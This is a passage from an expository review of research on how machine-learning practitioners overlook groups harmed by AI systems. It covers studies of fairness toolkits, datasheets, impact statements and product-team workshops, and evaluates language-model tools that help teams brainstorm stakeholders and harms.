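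The word "bias" can mislead people too. Some newcomers to fairness interviewed for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) understood it only as a statistical skew. One gave the example of a machine that adds its own noise to blood pressure readings. An engineer who understands the word this way could truthfully tell a manager that the team had checked for bias, even if the team had not compared any two groups of people.

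The range of cases people know can also be too narrow. Three participants had learned about AI's energy use from a well-known paper on large language models, and they acknowledged the problem only for those models. Others had picked up the popular advice to improve the data first, and did not realise that a model's design can also make it unfair.

### Toolkits, courses and conversations

Many engineers first encounter fairness through a toolkit such as Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) had practitioners think aloud about how they learned and used such software. Balayn and colleagues added a comparison between 20 participants who already knew one of the two toolkits and ten who had never used one and had no practical experience with fairness. All 30 planned a model to predict which patients would return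 to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then received a tutorial on a toolkit and did a similar task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed how the model's output might be unfair, compared different measures and considered ways to reduce the problem. But Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits led anyone to think about wider harms, such as those from a system with an objectionable purpose.

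Twelve of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 most experienced. They calculated every measure the toolkits offered without asking which one suited the case, and some declared the model satisfactory once the numbers passed an arbitrary threshold. This habit is especially unhelpful against blind spots, because extra measures do not add groups to the test.

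The newcomers' improvement may not be due to the toolkit. By the second task they had also spent a long time answering an interviewer's questions about harms, and some credited the conversation more than the toolkit. One said they would not have thought of some harms without those questions.

How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Ten participants had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all ten chose their measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned the measures mainly from code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. One participant who had taken a course built on case studies identified several harms, while four whose ethics courses had introduced toolkits mentioned none. These groups are very small, and people who go to conferences on AI ethics probably care about the subject already.

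Noritsyna expected people with toolkit experience to notice more sources of harm, but concluded that this experience made less difference than formal training in fairness or a job in the field. Her work is a bachelor's thesis that Balayn helped supervise, and the two studies almost certainly share their interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence. The comparison is also muddled, in ways that should have made toolkit users look better than they are. Many of them worked on fairness, several had worked for the toolkits' developers, and all knew that the researchers had recruited them for their toolkit experience. Noritsyna still found little difference, which is a reason to doubt that toolkit experience alone helps much.

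The two works disagree about whether general experience in machine learning helps people foresee harms. Balayn and colleagues report that people who had worked in the field for longer thought of more harms, even without a background in fairness. Noritsyna reports that senior data scientists without fairness training overlooked many sources of harm and concentrated on those that also reduce accuracy. Both readings are possible with 30 people who differ in seniority, training, job and motivation all at once.

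### An experiment with a datasheet

Random assignment avoids this problem. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether engineers notice more when they receive a *datasheet*, a document that describes a dataset's origin, contents and limits. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a fictional task from a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and eventually spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd had chosen the 171 photographs in the sample of training data so that about 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed men.

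Eleven of the 23 engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned what to do. Boyd then asked about their plans, what the model would and would not be useful for, and, only at the end, whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first named an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
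| While working, before any questions | 7 | 4 |
| During the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven engineers with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, compared with four without one, but the difference could easily be chance. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without a datasheet, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they mentioned their first issue. The one engineer who never named an issue had not opened the datasheet.

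Boyd had also written in the datasheet that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, so the experiment tested whether engineers notice a warning that someone else has already thought to include. A datasheet for a set of essays would help in the same way if its author had recorded the writers' first languages. If the author never thought of first language, every later user could overlook it too.

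The answers to the last question may matter more than the difference between the groups. By the end of the interview, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one issue, but seven did so only after Boyd asked directly. Those seven had the knowledge but had not used it, or had not mentioned it. Boyd suggests that engineers without a datasheet may have thought such matters were not part of the task.

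Still, this doesn't show that a simple question would reveal every blind spot. The most common concern was unrepresentative training data, and bias in face recognition is one of the best-known problems in AI. Boyd held the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Privacy also counted as an ethical issue, so an engineer could be credited with noticing an issue without naming any group.

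Even engineers who know a famous case of bias may fail to recognise the same problem in a dataset. One participant almost immediately mentioned *Coded Bias*, a project about racial and gender bias in face recognition, but then opened the folder of mostly white, mostly male faces and thought the data "almost uniformly distributed".

### Researchers who leave harms to others

The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 were a similar test, because the conference asked every author about harm directly. In the 35 papers that Boyarskaya and colleagues read, some authors passed the responsibility to others. One paper said that harm depends on users' motivation and warned that engineers might deliberately misuse the algorithm. Boyarskaya and colleagues also quote this paper as a good example, because it considered effects on researchers, engineers and society. Its authors identified people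 at risk but still treated protecting them as other people's responsibility.

Other authors used the nature of their work as a reason not to look further. One described the work as theoretical and concluded that its likely impact was theoretical too. Another argued that the benefits of basic research on public datasets far outweigh any risks "further downstream". Some authors used the statement to promote their work. Some papers about fairness did not mention that their own methods might have unwanted effects.

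To learn how researchers think about harm in their everyday work, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of them working mainly in AI or related areas, at ten research universities in North America. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 described a case from their own work. Yet none looked for such consequences in advance as a regular part of research. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

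The researchers mostly thought about consequences when required to, for example in a grant application or a conference's ethics statement. Otherwise, many assumed that somebody else was responsible. Some relied on university ethics boards, although under American rules these boards are supposed to protect a study's participants and not to consider its long-term effects on society. Several doctoral students relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. If such a student and professor worked together, neither would be looking for problems.

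Good intentions had a similar effect. One professor saw little sense in worrying about negative consequences because their work aims to reduce an existing social problem. Others thought their work was too obscure or at too early a stage to do harm, but none could say when they would need to start looking for problems.

Lack of knowledge mattered too. Junior researchers in particular felt unprepared, and several interviewees wanted guidelines or a collection of past mistakes. Some learned from a failure. One student changed research topics after commenters on Reddit raised a problem the student had not thought of. Another released a prototype and was surprised when members of the public tested it with more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Of the 18 who described consequences, 13 said the experience had changed their later decisions, and three of those 13 had abandoned a project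 or an idea.

NeurIPS has since replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that gives authors more guidance, which may help researchers who don't know where to begin. But it does not address a complaint Do and colleagues heard about such statements, that people think about harm when they write up a study rather than when they design it. The interviews are also a limited guide to product teams, because companies have customers who complain, whereas one interviewee said there are "no consequences in academia".

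### What product teams do when somebody asks

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) asked 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies about their own systems. The teams' products included chatbots, fraud detection, and software that summarises meetings or identifies skills in résumés. The researchers first interviewed a product manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven of the teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation.

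In the workshops, each team decided what good performance meant for its product and where people would use it. It then had to name the direct stakeholders most likely to get poor performance, and the demographic groups among them that were most at risk. The researchers gave examples of traits, such as race, age and gender. Finally, the team considered what data it would need and how it would judge the results.

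Every team named many more stakeholders than a single evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked the teams to rank them. The ranking led to more back-and-forth than any other part of the workshops, and to little agreement.

Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms. Many teams had no established way to ask the people affected, so they had to guess how severe a harm would be. One participant proposed multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group, which favours large groups. Suppose an essay scorer takes one point from each of 50,000 native speakers and ten points from each of 2,000 Korean speakers. The native speakers' problem would rank higher, with 50,000 points lost in total against 20,000, although each Korean speaker loses ten times as much.

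Three of the seven teams considered how easy a problem would be to fix. One participant mentioned British English, where the team could improve performance quickly, but later recognised that its speakers were unlikely to be among the worst served. Some teams also favoured groups for which they already had data or contacts, which a company seldom has for groups it has ignored in the past.

Participants also asked how a failure would look in a newspaper headline or whether it might go viral. Fear of bad publicity can help a group whose treatment is already in the news. One participant ranked speakers of African American English high for severity of harm and medium or high for publicity. But this criterion does little for people who can't attract attention, and companies that follow the headlines will mainly check for failures that have already happened.

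Teams often gave customers' needs the most weight. Almost every team described "market tiers", where the company launches a product first in the most profitable countries or languages. One manager worried that speakers of a third-tier language might get a useful feature two years late and fall further behind. The same manager objected to consulting only existing customers if 99% of them are white men in corporate America.

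On the fraud-detection team, a dispute about how to measure performance "came close to becoming a literal fight". The people responsible for catching fraud wanted a strict model, while the business side did not want to flag almost every client. The team gave in to the business side. The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion. The business side's preference happened to mean fewer false accusations overall, but nobody had considered whether the remaining ones would fall mainly on certain groups.

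The teams did little of this work on their own initiative. The researchers encouraged them to continue planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none of the seven discussed the subject again in that time, although some had other fairness work under way.

Participants gave practical reasons for doing so little. One said that the team had no budget for additional testing. Several had managers who wanted evidence of unfair performance before paying for an evaluation, but their teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. One manager, whose team declined the workshops, said that such work is very hard to prioritise without clear support and funding, because it does nothing for market share.

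### How much is ignorance and how much is priority

A team can miss a group for different reasons. Suppose, as an invented example, that an essay scorer treats ten groups unfairly. On its own, the team thinks of two and tests both. It leaves eight untested, three because nobody on the team could name them and five because nobody asked the members who could. In a workshop, the team names seven groups but can test only three. It now leaves seven untested, the same three that nobody could name and four that ranked too low.

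The team overlooked those five groups until the workshop, even though it had the necessary knowledge. Training would have helped little with these groups, since the team needed only a question and an hour to answer it. More money would help with the four groups that ranked too low. Only the last three require new knowledge, from training or from people outside the team.

Nobody has measured these shares for real products. Madaio and colleagues did not check the teams' lists against one from independent experts, and a team can name 20 stakeholders and still omit the one its product harms. The researchers' examples of traits may also have steered teams towards familiar groups. Most participants joined after seeing messages about fairness or hearing from colleagues, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most engineers. Six of the seven teams that completed the workshops worked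 on language technology.

Still, the studies suggest that ignorance is not the main obstacle when a harm is well known and the product serves a place the team knows. Nearly all the engineers in Boyd's study could name an issue when she asked. The product teams quickly listed more stakeholders than they could test for, then did nothing more until the next workshop.

Ignorance seems to matter more when companies expand into unfamiliar markets. One manager's team had to support many languages in which the manager had no expertise, and the team had no information about how wording could cause harm in them. Participants on every team felt pressure to expand into new places. Without experts or contact with the people affected, they suggested drawing on their own experiences and on data from colleagues. One participant pointed out that such data would come only from "people who type like us, talk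 like us".

Low priority also keeps teams ignorant over time. A team that never gets the budget to test third-tier languages never finds a failure there, so it has no past case to draw on when it builds the next product and no evidence to show its managers. Sending every engineer on a fairness course could then change little. Some of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed volunteered to work on harms outside their normal duties, and their companies may lose what they learn when they leave.

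### Making somebody responsible

Some practitioners want their employers to make the search compulsory. One workshop participant asked for a company-wide list of traits, because the possible traits seemed almost infinite. Each team would adapt the list to its product, and a team that had not at least considered every entry would be "missing a requirement". Most respondents to the survey by Holstein and colleagues wanted similar help with sub-populations. Boufaied and colleagues also call for formal processes, and for teams to agree on definitions of fairness with the people concerned.

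A compulsory list would give teams a reason to look and save each from starting from scratch. But teams may trust it too much, as the students trusted the shortened fault tree. If the same managers who set the market tiers also write the list, it may leave out the same people. For this reason, Madaio and colleagues doubt that company-wide guidance would reflect the needs of marginalised groups.

A legal duty to name the affected groups could have similar strengths and weaknesses. One practitioner who knew a toolkit but did not use it at work said that nobody had mandated it, and a legal duty would remove that excuse. However, the computer scientists who had to write impact statements often treated them as a formality. A company could meet a vaguely worded duty by naming women and ethnic minorities every time. A stricter rule could require it to record how it searched, whom it asked and which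 groups it decided not to test. Outsiders could then distinguish a group the team ranked low from one it never considered.

Managers can change the incentives without waiting for a law. Boyd recommends making ethical problems part of engineers' job descriptions and rewarding people who report them with good reviews and promotions. One of her participants thought it important that people can speak up without losing their jobs. She also suggests asking about ethical issues at irregular intervals, since engineers who see the same question on every form may get used to answering "no".

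## Exercises and AI tools that prompt teams with groups and harms

A broad question such as "Are there any ethical issues?" is hard to answer well because an engineer has to think of a person, a failure and a consequence at once. Many exercises for anticipating harm instead ask a series of narrow questions, each about one kind of person and one kind of failure. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used language models to write the questions and, increasingly, the answers.

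### One question per cell

An *ethical matrix* is a simple way to produce such questions. The ethicist Ben Mepham developed it to assess biotechnology in food production, and Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn later adapted it to AI. Each row is a stakeholder and each column is something the system might do wrong. In each cell, the team writes how that failure could harm that stakeholder. This example is for software that decides which job applicants get an interview.

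| Stakeholder | Rejects a qualified applicant | Recommends an unqualified applicant | Repeats the error for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Loses the chance of a job | Takes a job they can't do and may soon lose it | Gets rejected by every employer that uses the software |
| Other applicants | Little direct harm | Lose an interview to somebody less suitable | Stop applying to the company |
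| The applicant's family | Has less income than it could have had | Moves house for a job that doesn't last | Falls into debt |
| The hiring manager | Misses a good colleague | Has to retrain or dismiss the new employee | Gets a reputation for poor judgement |
| Non-native speakers | Lose interviews because of how they phrase their applications | Little direct harm | Remain rare in the company, so later training data include few of them |

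With the matrix, a team answers 15 questions instead of one. Almost anyone would think of the rejected applicant without it, but the third row prompts the team to consider people who never use the software.

The last row exists only because somebody already suspected that first language matters. If it were labeled "ethnic minorities" instead, a team could fill in every cell and still overlook non-native speakers. A matrix can help a team think of more harms to the listed groups, but somebody still has to think of the groups.

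A fixed checklist has the same weakness. It can also narrow a team's attention if the team assumes it is complete, as the students did with the shortened fault tree. Adding a row for "anyone else" might help a little, but the students had a similar category, "all other problems", and assigned far too few failures to it.

Companies can choose from many forms for assessing the impact of AI systems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) lists several, including Microsoft's impact assessment template, and looks for ways to engage practitioners who think responsible AI work doesn't concern them. There is less evidence that the forms work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which in one version interviewed job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine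 harms, but noted that researchers had rarely tested them.

### When listing becomes reviewing

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automates the ethical matrix. A user describes a planned system, and the language model GPT-3 suggests stakeholders. The software then writes a short scenario for each cell of the matrix. One scenario asks the reader to imagine being a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and to explain how this could harm them. The answers come from GPT-3 and from crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks.

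The matrix had 16 columns, one for each combination of four two-way distinctions. The system's error was a false positive or a false negative, happened once or repeatedly, and was either egregious or of unspecified severity. The scenario either named a type of harm, such as financial strain, or left it open.

Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five systems, for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring employees' messages and diagnosing disease. GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 examples of harm. The researchers judged only 7% not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense in context. Crowd workers had written nearly two-thirds of those 7%.

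Two of the four distinctions made little difference, though their wording may have been too subtle to matter. People and GPT-3 described similar kinds of harm whether the error happened once or repeatedly, and whether or not it was egregious. The direction of the error mattered more. When moderation software missed toxic posts, more of the answers were about groups being stereotyped or demeaned, and when it flagged harmless posts, more were about lost opportunities. A team filling in a matrix by hand could therefore start with the two directions of error and add other columns only if it has time.

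Combining answers from people and GPT-3 gave more variety than using either source alone. For the hiring system, crowd workers' answers covered 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder on average, GPT-3's covered 10.9, and the combined answers covered 13.6. But the study was designed to collect three answers per scenario from each source, so the combined list drew on about twice as many answers. Collecting six answers per scenario from one source might have produced some of the same gain.

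Nine people with expertise in responsible AI then looked through the results. All found sensible harms they thought they would have missed, and one had not considered the stress on content moderators. But several worried that the task had changed from thinking of harms to reviewing them. The tool produced an average of more than 800 examples per system, which would take almost seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. One interviewee wondered whether teams would simply copy the examples into their impact assessments. So some wanted teams to think for themselves first and use the tool as a check, while others wanted to give the examples to beginners who would otherwise start with nothing.

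Another interviewee thought a long list might persuade executives to pay for more legal work. That could help the teams Madaio and colleagues met, whose managers wanted evidence of unfairness before funding an evaluation. But a list of imagined harms is weak evidence, and a manager who finds several silly examples in it may dismiss the rest.

### A warning while people write prompts

Many people now build applications by writing a prompt that tells a language model what to do, and they may never fill in an impact assessment. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) designed a tool that works inside the software where people write prompts. They first consulted ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of these six usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

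Farsight compares the prompt with news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, and shows the most similar reports. A language model also suggests how people might use or misuse the application and what harms could follow. The user can open a diagram that branches from uses to stakeholders to harms, then add, change or delete branches.

Participants disagreed about some suggestions, such as one that students who do not use a mathematics tutoring app may feel left behind. Some considered this important, while others objected to counting harms to people who don't use a product. A team that took the second view would leave out every indirect stakeholder.

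To test Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser could cause, without any aid. They then used one of three aids to list harms from software that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms from an article summariser without an aid. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a "Lite" version without the branching diagram, and 14 used a document that combined Microsoft's guide to thinking about harms with a list of 20 harm types by Shelby and colleagues.

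People who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who used the Lite version listed 3.0 more. The group with the document listed 0.1 fewer. Practice alone can't explain the gains, since all three groups did the same tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the document was tiring to use, which may have hurt that group's final lists. The branching diagram seems unnecessary for this effect, because people did at least as well without it.

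The evidence on quality is weaker. Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each person had used. Average scores did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, so a change in quality could easily have gone undetected. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

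A longer list of harms may not cover more groups. After using Farsight, people thought more about how others would use a product, about indirect stakeholders and about harms that lead to further harms. Some who had read the document instead said they had begun to think more about under-represented social groups. That change could do more to reduce blind spots than listing two extra harms, but counting harms would not show it. The participants also wrote their last lists within the same session, so the study can't show whether they would remember to look for harms a month later.

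### Stories that spread people's answers

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories instead of a list of harm types, which few people find memorable. A language model plays several characters, such as a doctor and a patient trying a new health product, while a simulated "world" reacts to what they do. The model then condenses these events into a five-sentence story about how the product helps or harms someone.

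In the user study, 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, described the possible benefits and harms of an AI system. One group started immediately, a second read stories first, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts. Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms into 17 types taken from Shelby and colleagues.

Among people who had read no stories, 79.1% of answers fell into three types: damage to health or well-being (32.3%), loss of a service or benefit (24.2%) and loss of privacy (22.6%). The paper's abstract attributes the 79.1% to privacy and well-being alone, but those two add up to 54.9%.

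The researchers measured how evenly each group spread its answers using *Shannon entropy*. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into type *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

*H* is zero if everyone names the same type and about 4.1 if the answers are spread evenly over 17 types. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives a more interpretable figure, the number of equally common types that would produce the same *H*.

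| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Read stories | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Discussed stories with simulated experts | 3.70 | 13 |

The discussions seem to have broadened people's answers more than reading alone did. Only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms or violence that technology makes easier. But that group also engaged more with the subject before answering, which may explain some of the difference.

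An even spread of harms is not necessarily better. If privacy is the main danger of a stress monitor, a list that gives equal space to 17 types of harm will mislead the team. Entropy also doesn't measure whether people imagined the harms themselves or took them from the stories. In Zhao and colleagues' example simulation, a stress monitor notes "possible emotional masking" in a patient. One participant praised the stories for bringing up the "masking of feelings". A team could still benefit from borrowing an idea, but it would then depend on the model to generate it.

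The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits on the same kind of scale as before. Nobody rated how plausible the harms participants described were. Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn that its findings may not apply to clinicians or patients.

### Workshops with and without an AI assistant

The participants in these studies worked alone, but product teams often discuss harms in meetings. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested an AI assistant in meetings that used structured methods.

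In the *Futures Wheel*, a team writes a development, such as "most schools use essay scorers", in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next. It writes the answers in a ring around the centre, then asks the same question about each answer, until it has three rings. For example, teachers might drill the style that scores well, pupils might then stop writing in their own voice, and universities might then stop trusting school essays. This can help a team find indirect stakeholders.

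In *empathy mapping*, a team chooses a stakeholder and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues asked each team to choose one person they could relate to and one they couldn't. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues give reason to doubt that a team will guess a stranger's feelings correctly, but choosing someone they can't relate to at least makes the team consider a person unlike its members.

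The main study consisted of ten workshops with 54 people, mostly researchers, students and private-sector workers who did not normally work together. Six workshops dealt with a companionship chatbot, and four with a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams for each product had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which offered hints when asked, grouped ideas and found reports of related incidents. The chatbot teams used the Futures Wheel, empathy mapping or unstructured brainstorming, and the kidney teams used only the two structured methods. Each combination of product, method and assistance therefore had only one team.

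| Product | AI assistant | Benefits listed | Risks listed | Ways to reduce risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | yes | 68 | 96 | 78 |
| Companion chatbot | no | 29 | 80 | 54 |
| Kidney allocation | yes | 33 | 46 | 59 |
| Kidney allocation | no | 27 | 42 | 29 |

Teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the paper reports an increase of 22%, but its counts give 41%. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system, and a single talkative team could produce differences that small.

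Outside raters considered the chatbot risks that assisted teams identified more plausible (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56) and more severe (3.56 compared with 3.30), but not more novel. For the kidney system, the assistant made little difference to quality, although raters judged the risks more specific to the product and the remedies more effective. The raters were recruited online, worked in law or AI engineering, and used AI at least three times a week. They didn't have to know anything about transplants, so they may have been poor judges of which kidney risks mattered.

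Govers and colleagues think the assistant helped less with the kidney product because a team needs some expertise to build on a model's suggestions. The results fit that explanation, but other differences between the products could explain them equally well. If they are right, an assistant would help least where a team most needs outside knowledge.

People mostly turned to the assistant when they had run out of ideas or time. An earlier version had annoyed participants by offering ideas without being asked, and one called it "patronising". With the final version, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. One participant noticed that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

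Using the assistant on the chatbot also left people more confident, less anxious and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to friends or family. One participant said the exercise had shown how hard developers work to reduce risks. This added confidence may be justified if the team has found good remedies. But the teams had only written the remedies down, and a long list of them may reassure people about harms that nobody has fixed.

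### Simulated stakeholders who name others

These methods still depend on who the team thinks of as a stakeholder. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had a language model extend the list repeatedly:

1. The software starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators.
2. For each role, it asks a language model to answer as that person and name others whom the system affects or who have influence over it.
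3. It merges roles with nearly the same meaning, using a numerical measure of how similar their descriptions are.
4. It puts the same question to every new role, and stops when no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds.
5. It links each role to those it named, removes weak links and any that would form a loop, and has each role list risks after reading the lists of the roles that link to it.

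In a hypothetical example with an essay scorer, a teacher might name a colleague who supports pupils new to the country, and that colleague might name pupils who are still learning English. The loop could reach this affected group in two steps, even though nobody had put first language on a checklist. This works only if the model has enough information about schools to make both connections.

The software then ranks the risks by the position of the roles that raised them. One ranking favours roles with many links, and another uses *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. The idea is that someone who connects separate groups, such as a parent who deals with both a child and a school, may see problems that neither group sees.

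Zhou and colleagues used data from Govers and colleagues to compare the output with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in earlier workshops. The betweenness ranking scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than a single language model prompted for risks in the ordinary way.

The novelty score is hard to interpret because it covers only risks that matched something the practitioners had listed. A risk that the simulation produced but every practitioner missed received no score, although it would be the best example of a blind spot. Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched anything the tested systems produced, so a company that replaced its workshop with a simulation could lose many of the risks its own staff would have named.

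In the second test, 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, formed 11 teams and used the Futures Wheel to list the risks of a companion chatbot. Five teams first read a report of risks from the practitioners, and the other six read a report with the same number of risks from the simulation. The table gives the average number of risks each team then listed.

| Ring of the Futures Wheel | After the practitioners' report (5 teams) | After the simulation's report (6 teams) |
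|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams that had read the simulation's risks listed more economic, social and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4) and more problems in how people relate to the chatbot (8.2 compared with 6.0). These two categories accounted for the whole difference. Teams given the practitioners' report listed slightly more risks to privacy and security.

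The result is encouraging, but each average covers only five or six teams, so one very productive team could shift it. The researchers counted and classified the risks in this test but didn't rate how plausible they were, and third-ring consequences are often speculative. Because all 11 teams started with a report, the study can't show whether either report was better than none. It is also unclear whether the teams thought of more groups, since the largest gains were in types of harm.

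Zhou and colleagues warn that a model can also reproduce stereotypes of marginalised communities when it simulates people. They want companies to use these simulations only to prepare for work with real participants, never as evidence for auditors.

### Working backwards from causes and past incidents

A team may know that an applicant could unfairly lose a job without knowing which part of the system to change. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, therefore put five causes in the columns of an ethical matrix: unrepresentative training data, a poor measure of what matters, a badly designed model, misleading tests, and use in a setting the designers had not intended. The health-cost algorithm belongs in the second column because it used spending to measure illness.

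They made 40 scenarios by combining these causes with four stakeholders in each of two fields, hiring and disease diagnosis. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 university students read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 also answered for all 40 scenarios. Each cell of the main matrix lists the harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most common choices if no harm reached half.

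ECHO measures which harms people associate with a cause. Agreement among them can help a team decide where to start, but it is a poor way to find blind spots. If only one student in 50 realises that a flawed measure could disadvantage non-native speakers, a majority rule will discard that answer. Tantalaki and colleagues also provide a fuller matrix that keeps the less common choices, but it can't include a harm that was missing from the list people chose from.

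The rows also covered few stakeholders. The language model had suggested many, and the researchers reduced them to four per field, partly for practical reasons. For hiring, they kept the applicant, the developer, the company and "marginalized applicant groups". A respondent could fill in that last row without thinking of any particular group.

Past failures are a more concrete source of ideas. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 incidents involving AI and similar technologies and built software that ranks them by relevance to a new product. The first version compared products with incidents on eight features, such as field of use, intended users and type of output, and on how similar their descriptions were. It showed the five most relevant incidents, and a language model explained how something similar might happen with the new product.

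A language model rated these suggestions above those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from the following 20 months. The second result suggests that the ranking also works for products not used to train it, but it doesn't show that those products later caused the harms in question. Another language model supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so both figures may partly reflect agreement between models.

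Twenty-one people then tried the tool, and their comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features, including which vulnerable groups an incident had affected. The original eight features had described a product's intended users but not the people it might harm. After the additions, the judge preferred the tool's suggestions in 91.4% of comparisons. The judge was also using new criteria by then, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra features alone.

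### Do models miss the same groups as their makers?

Some evidence suggests that language models repeat familiar harms. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which models asked about AI risks often gave general concerns such as privacy and bias. In the workshops, Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or could not do, while those people suggested extended further into society and the future. The simulation's most novel risk, raised by the simulated parent, was that users might rely too much on a companion chatbot. It received the top score of 5, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier literature had already described it.

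People also repeat familiar harms. Most answers from participants who read no stories fell into three types, and the teams that read the practitioners' report listed more privacy risks than the others. A team can also miss a harm that researchers know well. Liang and colleagues published their test of AI-text detectors in 2023, so a model trained on later text may list the risk that such detectors mislabel non-native writers' work as AI-generated. That suggestion would help an engineer who has never heard of the problem.

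The danger is greater for groups that rarely appear in the training data, or appear mostly in stereotypes. Seth and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo filled its stories about Indian weddings with people from dominant castes, and a similar model might also leave Dalits out of a list of stakeholders. Adding crowd workers may not correct this. AHA!'s crowd workers were English speakers in North America, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that the crowd and the model could reflect the same status quo.

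Five engineers who write separate lists will probably overlook somewhat different groups, but five companies that consult the same model may also all overlook the same ones. The risk seems highest when a company uses a model to list the harms of a product built on that same model. No study described here measured this overlap, though *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) examines which categories of harm different models list and in what proportions.

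A team can reduce these risks with little effort by writing its own list first, then consulting more than one model and asking each about the particular country and field. AHA! was tested with GPT-3, the workshop assistant with GPT-4.1 and ECHO with ChatGPT-4, so current models may do better. But a model that knows more facts can still have gaps, and, as the kidney allocation results showed, a team may be unable to judge or develop the model's suggestions.

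### No comparison with harms that occurred

These studies measured how many harms people named, how varied or novel the harms were, how plausible they seemed to raters, or how relevant past incidents seemed. None checked a list of harms against what later happened, so a tool could do well on every measure and still omit the group that a product goes on to treat unfairly.

Researchers could test this with products released several years ago. They would give teams only the information available before release, let half the teams use the tool, and compare the teams' lists with failures documented since. The language model would have to be trained only on data from before those failures, because otherwise it might repeat them from its training data. AHA! could not serve as such a test because real incidents had inspired its five scenarios.

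Records of incidents are also incomplete, especially for people whose complaints nobody reports. And if a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the harm never enters the records, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Testing the system itself would avoid both problems. For example, if a tool warns that an essay scorer may treat non-native speakers unfairly, a team with suitable essays can use a disaggregated evaluation to check the warning before release.

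## Asking people outside the team

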